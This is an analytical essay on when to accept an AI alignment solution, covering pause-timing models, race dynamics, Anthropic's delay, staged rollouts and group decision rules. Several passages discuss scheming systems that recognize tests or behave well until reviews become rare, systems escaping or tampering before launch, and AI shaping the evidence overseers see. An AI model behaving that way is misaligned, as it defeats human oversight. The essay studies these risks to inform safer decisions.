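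At those rates, the risk falls by about 30% in the first three and a half months and has nearly halved after 1.3 years. The next five years reduce the remaining risk by only 23%. People die throughout the pause, so the early part reduces the risk most for each life lost. If the capable system already exists, the best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. With a starting risk of 50%, launching after 1.3 years carries a risk of about 26%.

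A pause would do more harm if the world became more dangerous in the meantime, for example because weaker AI systems had helped people make biological weapons. If the death rate doubled, the best pause for a 20% starting risk would shrink from 1.3 years to less than seven months. Medical progress would make the best pause longer. If people were already dying as rarely as Bostrom expects after a successful launch, the best pause for a 50% starting risk would be 6.3 years, or nearly 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5%.

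If people could also control how soon the capable system arrived, they would often do best to hurry towards it and then pause before launching it, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is due in five years, safety research will cut the risk by 5% a year until then, and the risk is 20% today. In the model, people should build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch it 3.7 years before it would have arrived by default.

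This advice depends heavily on a burst of safety progress that nobody has yet observed. The model also places all of the AI danger at launch, which assumes that developers could keep a finished superintelligence in a laboratory for a year without relying on its alignment. If the system could escape or tamper with their work, part of the critical try would come before the pause, and rushing to reach the pause would bring that danger on sooner.

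### Letting the tests set the date

People can also use a pause to find out how dangerous the system is. To model this, Bostrom assumes that the risk when the capable system first exists is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work then reduces the risk on the same schedule as before, and developers run a test each time it has cut the risk by another fifth. The probability that a system fails the test equals its risk at that moment, so a system with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time.

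In the scenario above, the first test comes after about ten weeks. By then, safety work has lowered the average of the seven possible risks from 50% to 40%. Developers should lower their estimate to about 24% if the system passes and raise it to about 64% if it fails. A single pass makes the worst possibilities much less likely, but it does not distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one very well.

Bostrom finds the best policy by working backwards. At each moment, for each thing the developers might believe about the risk, he compares the value of launching with the value of waiting for more safety work and further tests. Under the resulting policy, the launch date depends on the evidence instead of being fixed in advance. Developers who follow it wait 1.4 years on average if the system's starting risk was really 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Without tests they could not tell these cases apart,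 and their best policy would be to wait 3.9 years in both.

In this scenario, testing lengthens the average wait to about five years and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, where research stays productive for longer, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the average risk. Testing still helps there, because developers launch early mainly when the results are good. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

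In the model, a system with a 99% risk passes only one test in a hundred. Real tests could be much less reliable, because a system may recognize that it is being tested. Under Bostrom's rule, a scheming system that did well in these tests would bring its own launch forward.

### Whose lives count?

How long a person should want to delay a launch depends on their age. In the basic model, if the risk falls by 10% a year, an 85-year-old who expects to live eight more years should want a launch once the risk is below about 54%, while a child with 70 years left should want to wait until it is about 11%. Bostrom argues more generally that old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. He thinks a society that gives extra weight to whoever is worst off should probably launch earlier than his other models suggest.

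As long as safety research makes progress, repeatedly recalculating the best delay would not postpone the launch forever, because the acceptable risk stays the same while the actual risk falls towards it. One reader had worried that it would, since people would have an average of 40 years left at each recalculation and would choose the same delay again. Bostrom describes a more plausible way to delay forever, in which the people who decide are always healthy adults who would personally do better to wait, so each new group of them may postpone the launch again.

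Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly objected that it leaves out everyone who has not been born. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the discussion of the paper that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a faint hope of immortality. The arithmetic requires at least a 3% chance of success, so it does not support gambling on a truly faint hope. But a medieval generation offered a 5% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 95% chance of extinction would have had to accept, and almost certainly nobody would be alive today.

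Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought the model also misrepresents the people it does count. He said people want their children to have good lives and the world not to end, and that counting years of life and their quality leaves most of this out. Bostrom replied that he had discussed people's concern for relatives, which can favour either answer because people love their parents as well as their children. He also said he "would not argue that this is the correct stance", only that it might be part of a more plausible view.

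Others defended the person-affecting view as closer to how people behave. One pointed to falling birth rates, decades of weak action on climate change, and a survey in which people asked in the simplest way did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. This is evidence that most people care more about the living than about distant generations, but it doesn't show that they don't care at all whether those generations exist.

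One reader raised a more uncomfortable objection, based on a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. The first model would then make it acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain if the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. The reader thought almost everyone would find this deal monstrous. It is still better in one respect than a 97% chance of killing everybody, since the survivors could have children and rebuild.

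Bostrom answered that the first model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that his later models include things it leaves out. He added that killing people may be morally different from letting a technology develop, even if the numbers are the same, and that the deal would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. These are good reasons to reject the deal, but they are also reasons to think that life expectancy is a poor guide to what anyone may do to other people, including by taking the gamble.

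In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar complaint about consent. He points out that Bostrom does not mention it, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. Consent may be the weakest point of the surgery analogy, because a patient who chooses a dangerous operation risks only their own life, while the developers of a superintelligence would risk everyone's, including the lives of people who had refused.

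Häggström also doubts that people would want the deal. He expects that the average person, if they took the question seriously at all, would accept well below a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He knows that a defender could say people misunderstand their own interests, but he is unwilling to override their wishes when the risk of killing everyone is 95%.

His harshest criticism is that Bostrom can argue for haste and then say the argument was only an exercise. Bostrom did write that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, and he listed many ways a pause could go wrong. But he also wrote, without qualification, that developing superintelligence is like surgery and unlike Russian roulette, and a reader who saw only the abstract could easily take the paper as advice.

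Some critics accepted the focus on living people but thought Bostrom had neglected other ways to save them. He calculates what would happen if medicine cut death rates before the launch, but never estimates how likely that is. Others mentioned cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait, but he doubted that cryonics would catch on, since hardly anyone has signed up for it in decades.

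### If future generations count

Bostrom used to be better known for the opposite conclusion. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars, and if each could support 10¹⁰ people, it could hold 10²³ people at a time. Every second of delay in settling it would therefore prevent more than ten trillion lives.

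The paper uses this to argue for safety, although it looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a century would lose only a tiny fraction of what is possible, whereas extinction would lose all of it. If the future could last a billion years, 1% of it would be ten million years. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of extinction or permanent ruin by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

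The 2026 paper is less of a reversal than Häggström suggests. Bostrom already wrote in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people must balance the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age first, and should therefore put more weight on speed.

The ten-million-year figure assumes that once people get past the present danger, they will stay safe for a very long time. If humanity instead always faced a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, it could expect to last about 1,000 years, and avoiding one percentage point of risk today would be worth a delay of only about ten years. A delay that long would also be dangerous in itself, because something else could wipe people out in the meantime.

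One defender of faster development also objected on moral grounds, complaining that if 10²³ possible people count, the eight billion real ones become a rounding error, and called this a "ghastly moral stance". But people can give future generations some weight without giving them that much. Another reader recalculated Bostrom's basic model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. These people would expect to live for about 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

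### The same launch on both views

Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom cites, allows a direct comparison of the two views. In the model, the only goal is for humanity to survive and reach a good future. Waiting makes AI safer but leaves humanity exposed to other causes of extinction. Under these assumptions, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the proportional increase in the chance of a successful launch exceeds the chance of going extinct that year.

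If h is the yearly rate of extinction from other causes and safety research reduces the AI risk at a steady rate r, people should launch once the AI risk falls to

p* = h/(h + r)

This is almost the same as Bostrom's rule, but it uses the rate at which humanity might die out instead of the rate at which individuals die. Suppose the AI risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, so r is about 0.105.

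| What people want to preserve | Yearly rate of loss while they wait | Launch once the AI risk is below | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lives of people now alive, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| Humanity, if other extinction risks are 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| Humanity, if other extinction risks are 0.01% a year | 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years |

The evidence about the alignment solution is the same in all three rows, but the acceptable risk differs by a factor of about 200.

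With other extinction risks of 0.1% a year, waiting 29 years instead of 8 months would raise humanity's chance of reaching a good future from about 81% to 96%. At Bostrom's death rate, about half of the people now alive would die before the launch, and average life expectancy would fall from about 1,120 years to 690. At the real death rate, fewer people would die, but the number would still be well over a billion.

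Faster research would bring the two views closer together. If it halved the risk every year, people who cared only about the living should wait 2.6 years before launching, and people who cared only about humanity's survival should wait about seven.

Binder's formula also implies that better safety research can increase the danger if the wrong people use it. Suppose a government sees a 2% chance each year that an enemy will destroy it, and cares only about its own survival. It would launch its AI once the risk of catastrophe fell to about 16%. A new technique that cut the risk from 25% to 15% might persuade it to launch, even though humanity as a whole should wait until the risk was below 1%.

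## What is lost when a sound solution is rejected?

Rejecting a sound solution does damage only through what happens next. If everyone waits, the harm is a delay. If the developer falls back on a weaker method, people get the system they were worried about with less protection. If a rival goes ahead, the developer may have protected nobody by being cautious.

### When declining is the bigger risk

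Imagine a developer that thinks its solution has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. If it declines, a rival will launch a system of its own with probability q, and the rival's system carries a 20% risk. Assume for now that a successful launch by the developer removes the danger from the rival. Accepting then carries a 5% risk and declining carries a risk of 20% × q, so declining is more dangerous when

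0.2q > 0.05, which is the same as q > 25%

If q is 60%, rejecting the solution carries a 12% risk of catastrophe, seven percentage points more than accepting it. That difference is a weighted average of two cases. There is a 95% chance that the solution is sound, in which case rejecting it raises the risk from zero to 12%. There is a 5% chance that it is unsound, in which case rejecting it lowers the risk from 100% to 12%.

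| What happens after the developer declines | Risk of catastrophe | Compared with accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone waits a year, and the developer launches once research has cut its risk to 3% | 3% | 2 points lower, but a year later |
| The developer uses an older method with a 10% risk | 10% | 5 points higher |
| A rival goes ahead with probability 10% | 2% | 3 points lower |
| A rival goes ahead with probability 60% | 12% | 7 points higher |

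The example depends heavily on the assumption that an aligned system would deal with the rival. If it has only a 50% chance of doing so, accepting exposes people to both systems, and declining is worse only if q exceeds about 48%. If the chance is below about 21%, declining is safer even when the rival is certain to go ahead. A developer that cites competition as a reason to accept therefore has to explain what its system would do about the competitor, and some people may find that answer as alarming as the competitor.

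### Who estimates the rival's risk?

The developer usually supplies all of these numbers itself. In the discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone by supposing that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance if a competitor does. By the same formula, Anthropic should keep going if a competitor is more than 50% likely to do so. The case for going first disappears if competitors would do just as well as Anthropic, and nobody has measured the difference.

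People also tend to trust their own work more than a competitor's. Suppose two developers each have a solution with a 10% risk, and each halves its own figure and doubles the other's. Each then estimates a 5% risk for its own solution and 20% for the other's, so it will launch if it thinks the other is more than 25% likely to. Each would correctly expect the other to launch but wrongly think its own launch was safer. Since both solutions actually carry a 10% risk, declining is never more dangerous than launching.

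More rivals make restraint harder to justify. If each of ten rivals has a 5% chance of going ahead, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 40%.

A developer's actions can also change q. If it declines publicly and explains why, rivals may become more cautious or a government may step in. If q falls from 40% to 20% as a result, the risk from declining falls from 8% to 4%, and declining becomes the better choice. But rivals might instead see an opportunity to win its customers and staff.

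Amodei believes that a leading company can pull others towards safer behaviour, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic hires someone who chose it for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such refusals, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

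The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its own safety practices are still far from adequate. Amodei himself says the method also works for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. That weakens the argument that Anthropic has to stay in front to improve the others.

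### Lead time

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research treats a developer's lead over its rivals as time it can use for safety work. In his plan, AI systems take over the work of making their successors safe. They also have to handle what he calls exogenous risks, dangers from outside the project. These include misaligned systems built by other companies, hostile governments, terrorists who misuse AI, and dangers unrelated to AI. By default, handling these risks means staying ahead of rivals.

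Keeping each new generation of AI aligned takes time beyond what it takes to make it more capable. If that adds up to three months and the nearest rival is one month behind, the project doesn't have enough time. But Greenblatt thinks the AI systems could gain time by coordinating with foreign adversaries, sabotaging them, or arguing for new policies. They could also publish their alignment methods, which would make rivals' systems less dangerous.

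He guesses that if the first systems are good enough, they have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month, though he puts a question mark after the figure. His estimate assumes that those systems are not scheming, so a developer cannot use it to decide whether to accept them. It is more useful for judging what is lost in a false rejection, because it describes how well things might go if the solution is sound.

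A company that is four months ahead could spend three months rechecking its solution and leave one for the AI systems. The recheck may have saved everyone if the solution was unsound, but if it was sound, the company has used most of its lead to learn that it could have started sooner. Greenblatt doubts that anyone will know how much time the systems need, so developers would have to guess how to divide their lead.

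Outside dangers may even justify building systems so capable that people can't be confident they are aligned. Greenblatt gives the example of systems capable enough for a project to quickly slow other developers down. The reasoning is valid, but a developer that wanted to go faster could also use it as an excuse.

### Leaving the work with people

When a developer refuses to hand its safety research to AI systems, people continue to supervise it. Clymer argues that this is not perfectly safe, because people leak secrets, poison training data, make mistakes and stop paying attention after too many false alarms, and some might collude with a misaligned system. His standard for a handoff therefore compares the AI agents with the people they would replace.

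Rejecting a sound solution could mean losing a considerable amount of safety research. If AI agents work ten times as fast as people, they can do about five years of human work in six months.

Clymer's comparison covers only the dangers from a developer's own systems, and it can favour a handoff that is still very dangerous, as long as people would do worse. People also have an advantage over the agents, because a thousand copies of one model might all fall for the same bad argument, and human supervisors might notice it spreading. Clymer's case for the agents requires that their failures be no more alike than those of a group that includes people. He also agrees that AI systems should face much stricter checks than human staff, because people have far more experience of how humans behave.

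### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

Governments can make the same argument from competition as companies, and they can also use military force. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence should be afraid to race. Those reasons assume that the first country to build it would gain a military advantage decisive enough to defeat another country's nuclear deterrent, and that governments know this.

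A country that was losing such a race would then have good reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before the system was ready. The leader could avoid this if its rival did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race. It could try to hide the project, but something so large is hard to hide. Or the rival might hold back because it still expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

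If the leading country avoided war, it might still lose control of a system that could defeat any army, including its own. Katzke and Futerman think the racers' own assumptions make this more likely, because only very fast progress could give one country such a lead before others caught up. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could use it to seize power at home, so an American project meant to protect democracy might end it.

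In one example, an American government sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the government thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as human extinction, it should build, because 10% is the smaller risk. But if it cared only about human survival, and a Chinese system was just as likely to escape control, not building would carry a risk of only 2% (20% × 10%). The government in this example therefore races only because it considers a rival's success a catastrophe.

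*The Manhattan Trap* also disputes the idea that countries are doomed to race even if they would all be better off stopping. In its numerical example, each of two countries gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table, read in the usual order, reverses this last pair, which would contradict its text.) If s is the probability that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 10s on average and racing is worth

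2s + (1 − s) = 1 + s

Holding back is better for a country whenever s, the chance that the other also holds back, is above one in nine, or about 11%, so each needs only a little trust in the other. But if winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back, and if it were worth more than 10, racing would always be better. So the conclusion depends on how much leaders value winning alone, and those who expected to win a war or keep control of the system would value it at more than 2.

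The argument works best against a government that wants to race for military reasons. It is weaker against a company that fears a careless competitor, since the company may want to build superintelligence first even if it gave nobody a military advantage.

### An agreed halt

An international halt would lower q for every developer at once. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a halt led by the United States and China. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, it might last a couple of years.

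Their agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and regulators would have to approve and monitor any run above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so nobody could legally train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models. The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would have access to large collections of AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

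Scher and colleagues admit that this would cost industry a lot, give up beneficial uses of AI and create some opportunities for authoritarian control. They also admit that the political will does not exist yet. Better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations, so the limits might have to fall over time.

A halt can be worthwhile even if somebody might cheat. Suppose the developer whose solution has a 5% risk holds back, and there is a 10% chance that somebody else runs a secret project. If that project had a 40% risk, holding back would carry a 4% risk, which is still better than accepting. If secrecy made the people running it so careless that the risk rose to 60%, holding back would carry a 6% risk, which is worse than accepting.

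People who want an agreement disagree about what to do during negotiations. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Amodei would also try to coordinate with China, but without stopping development. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment.

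### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. Several would put more dangerous developers in charge. AI development might move underground or to less cooperative countries. A pause that exempts national security might move it from companies to the military, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent alignment work.

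Other losses concern timing. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, capability could jump suddenly when it ends. People would then have missed the chance to learn from the systems in between, and the case for aligning AI in small steps relies on that learning.

Governments might also build a powerful surveillance system to enforce a pause, and the pause might become a permanent ban. If the rules are badly written, companies might satisfy them with paperwork that does nothing to reduce the danger.

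Bostrom gives no probabilities for these dangers, some of which apply mainly to badly designed pauses. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research from people who want an alternative to stopping. His list is a reason to examine the details of a pause, but it doesn't show that a typical pause would do more harm than good.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. According to the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. No incident had prompted the decision.

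Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project's model estimated that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic continued its other research.

The two assessments are compatible, because a company can lose sales by releasing a model six weeks late while its research hardly slows down. If the forecast is right, though, Anthropic gave up much less than six weeks of its research lead, and the world gained very little time. The delay may still be useful if the company trains a better-aligned model in January, or if the model is harder to steal.

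Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model and found that this 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers lose little while they wait because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

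By comparison, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a shared limit on the computing power companies spend on improving capabilities could gain about a year. That would be a large gain if AI systems are about to take over AI research. All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expect this to happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

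Some readers suspected that Anthropic had given up nothing. One wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining another model and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. Outsiders cannot easily tell from the announcement whether Anthropic gave anything up, and it is too soon to know whether rivals will copy the delay or take advantage of it.

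### Why nobody notices a false rejection

Nobody will find out what would have happened if Anthropic had started in November. Even if the January model turns out well, that won't show whether the delay was necessary, because the earlier model might have turned out well too.

A standard that is too strict is hard to correct because the board doesn't see which of the solutions it rejected were sound. Suppose a board reviews 100 solutions, half of them sound, for uses where failure is survivable. It accepts 35 sound solutions and 5 unsound ones, and rejects 15 sound ones and 45 unsound ones. Users soon discover the five failures, and the board responds by tightening its standard. It may then reject 25 sound solutions instead of 15, but it will see only that fewer of the solutions it accepts are failing.

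The effects of a false rejection are also easy to blame on something else. If a rival launches a misaligned system, people will blame the rival, and few will ask whether a cautious developer could have prevented the disaster with a method it had rejected. If the rival's launch goes well, people will still learn little about whether the rejected method was sound.

Commercial pressure corrects some of these errors. A company that holds back a profitable model loses money every day, so it has a strong reason to reconsider. It has less reason to reconsider a rejected method that would have made its models safer but slower or more expensive. The pressure is just as strong when the rejection was right, so it can also push a company into accepting an unsound solution.

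Banks have a similar problem, because they normally don't learn whether the people they refused would have repaid their loans. A bank can find out by lending to a few of them anyway. Similarly, a developer can keep testing rejected methods on weak models. It can also record why it rejected each method, so that later evidence can overturn the decision. But tests on weak models could not settle whether a method would have worked on a system able to take over.

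## Who should decide, and by what procedure?

For now, a developer usually decides whether to rely on its own alignment solution. The decision procedure should make it hard to accept an unsound solution through haste, luck or wishful thinking, but still allow a sound one to be accepted when the evidence is good enough. This aim is more useful than the advice, often given, to be as conservative as possible. A developer that rejected every solution would never accept an unsound one, but it might leave superintelligence to a rival with weaker methods.

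### What a cautious procedure includes

The simplest measure is to make refusal the default, so that nobody may rely on a solution until the people in charge have explicitly accepted it. Carlsmith mentions a looser arrangement, possible in principle, in which automated alignment research keeps running while people evaluate the results and step in only if they find a problem. The two arrangements differ most when people can't tell what to think of an AI system's work, a failure Carlsmith calls cluelessness, because the work then continues under the looser arrangement but stops if refusal is the default.

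Refusal by default prevents an unsound solution from being accepted because nobody objected. It also makes it easy to reject a sound solution by never reviewing it, so the people in charge should have to reconsider the refusal by a set date.

Another measure is to set the criteria before anyone sees the results. Suppose there are five reasonable ways to score an audit, and an unsound solution has an independent 10% chance of passing under each. A developer that chooses the scoring method after seeing the results has a 41% chance of finding one that the solution passes.

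Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* contains a small example of criteria fixed in advance. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It said it would compare the two sets of findings in a report, and set a deadline of January 2027. In October it announced that it had met the goal early. Anyone can check the result against the original wording, which the company keeps online, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

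Independent replication catches results that the first team got through luck, mistakes or cheating. It can also rescue a sound solution that the first team rejected because of a bug, so it can reduce both false acceptances and false rejections. It works only to the extent that the second team is independent, because two teams that use the same tests will miss the same faults. Amodei wants the law to require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, as well as evaluators who work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

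Limiting repeated attempts makes it less likely that an unsound solution will be accepted by luck. If 99% of sound solutions and 10% of unsound ones pass a test, and each attempt is independent, allowing one retry cuts the share of sound solutions rejected from 1% to 0.01% but raises the share of unsound ones accepted from 10% to 19%. After ten attempts, 65% of unsound solutions would have passed at least once. A developer that has repaired a real fault should be able to try again, so a sensible rule would require it to explain the failure first. The rule would also have to count attempts at the same basic idea together, or a developer could get around the limit by changing a few training examples.

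Taking reversible steps first limits the damage from a false acceptance, though it does not make one less likely. A waiting period gives people time to find a fault before the system does anything important, but it helps only if someone uses that time to look.

All these measures take time, and some of them raise the rate of false rejection, so they are most worthwhile for decisions that people could not undo.

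### A pilot in three stages

Regulators already use several of these measures together. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne treatments. The pilot runs for one year and covers only mild to moderate acne (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*), and the system refers severe or complicated cases to a doctor.

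ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, for up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system referred to a doctor.

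The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If the state does nothing, the pilot stays in its current stage.

These criteria are less demanding than they look. If 500 patients in a row suffer no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about one in 170, at 95% confidence. That risk is tolerable for acne cream because a patient who reacts badly can stop using it and see a doctor.

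Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, criticized the staged design in May, warning Utah that human review in pilots of this kind becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This criticism is strongest for harm that patients don't notice. A physician will hear about a rash, but if the system prescribes a needlessly strong cream that causes no obvious trouble, the chance that a physician will review that prescription is only one in ten.

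Utah has also had a dispute about who should decide. In January the state agreed to let an AI system from another company, Doctronic, renew existing prescriptions. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce defended the state's vetting and monitoring in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which reports that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

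The Utah Office of AI Policy could not have approved the renewals alone. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency that regulates an industry also has to agree. Two public bodies had agreed to the renewals, but most of the licensing board still objected. A rule that requires several approvals therefore has to specify whose, and the people best placed to spot a fault may not have the authority to approve.

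Staged rollout works for a system that prescribes acne treatment because later patients are much like earlier ones. A bad prescription harms one patient, a physician can usually recognise it, and other people can still correct it.

None of this holds when people first give an AI system enough power to take over. Its record comes from before it had that power, and if its next decision goes badly, people may be unable to review it afterwards. Developers also can't grant the ability to take over in small steps and check how the system uses it at each one.

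A schedule that relaxes oversight after a run of good behaviour could even help a scheming system, which would only have to behave well until the reviews became rare. Stages are still useful for everything before the last step, but for that step people have to rely on other evidence, such as the results of a method for detecting hidden aims that they have tested on many other models.

### When any one of ten can act

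A careful procedure inside one company does not protect people from mistakes at other companies. Suppose that ten developers are considering the same unsound solution, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting it. The chance that at least one accepts it is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

When each member of a group can act alone, the group does what its most optimistic member wants, and that member is often the one who has made the biggest mistake. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even if everyone means well and nobody is racing.

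Each developer would have to cut its own chance to about 0.5% to bring the overall chance back to 5%. So a standard that would be right for a sole developer is about ten times too lax when there are ten.

The 40% figure assumes that the developers make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same tests, they would tend to be wrong together, and at the extreme the chance would stay at 5%. But then agreement among ten developers would not be reassuring.

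Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to what the rest of the group would do, even when confident that the others are wrong. Developers could turn this into a rule that nobody goes ahead until a certain number of them have accepted the solution. The table assumes that each developer also has an independent 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound solution.

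| Developers who must accept | Chance that the group accepts an unsound solution | Chance that it rejects a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 40% | 0.00001% |
| 3 of 10 | 1.2% | 0.008% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.0003% | 3.3% |
| 10 of 10 | Practically zero | 89% |

Giving every developer a veto removes the unilateralist's curse but lets one mistaken developer block a sound solution. Requiring three acceptances makes it rare both to accept an unsound solution and to reject a sound one. Both errors are also less common than if a single developer decided alone, who would accept an unsound solution 5% of the time and reject a sound one 20% of the time. Real developers share too many methods to achieve error rates this low, but even a second opinion helps if the people giving it could have reached a different conclusion.

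*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research and the other developers, once notified, pause related work. They all resume only after analysing the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds. Developers could use the same scheme for failed alignment tests. In the example of the ten developers, those who correctly rejected the solution would then stop the one who didn't.

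The weakness is that a pause depends on a developer looking for trouble and finding it. A company that ran fewer tests would interrupt its own work less often, so someone would have to set a minimum amount of testing. A false alarm at one company would also stop work at all of them.

A government could overcome the curse within its own borders. Amodei wants the US government to be able to block a frontier model's training and internal use, as well as its release, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland agrees, although he expects "many huge problems" and thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He considers giving the government this power better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own activities in the public interest.

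Lifland's group puts more hope in a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Officials could enforce a cap without judging whether any alignment solution works, which is an advantage when nobody knows how to judge this reliably. But a cap only provides more time, and somebody still has to decide whether to accept a solution when it ends.

### Should people keep the final say?

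In all these procedures, people make the final judgement. Some writers think people should never give that up, and others think they will have to.

When people refuse a solution, they can usually accept it later. But if they let AI systems decide which solutions to accept, they may be unable to take that power back, because the systems could choose their own successors and shape the evidence that people see. Letting an AI system decide whether a solution is sound is also circular, because it means relying on whatever method aligned that system. People who do this have already accepted one solution without the AI's help.

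Some people who favor delegating a great deal to AI systems still want humans to keep certain decisions. Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposes handing nearly all safety research to AI systems, but he wants those systems to remain open to correction by some group of people. He also wants people to settle long-run questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth.

The main argument against human control of the decision is that people may be worse judges than an AI system. A system that had read every relevant experiment might notice a flaw that a human board missed, or see that the board's worry was confused. If its judgement was better, human control would make it more likely both that a flawed solution is accepted and that a sound one is rejected. But it is hard to find out whether its judgement is better. People can compare their forecasts with an AI system's on questions with known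 answers, but no such question closely resembles whether a superintelligence will behave well once it can take over.

Greenblatt also thinks that refusing to defer to AI systems will become uncompetitive and then infeasible. He says systems about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast. If so, each day they spent waiting for a person would lose a month of work at human speed, and a developer that checked everything would soon fall behind one that didn't.

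This is a strong argument against requiring human approval for every research decision, but a weaker one against requiring it for a few large ones. If a board met once for each new generation and took a week, the delay would use up time in which a system could have done about seven months of work at human speed. That would still be a lot in a close race, but the other systems could keep working while the board considered one of them. An agreement that bound every developer would also remove much of the competitive pressure.

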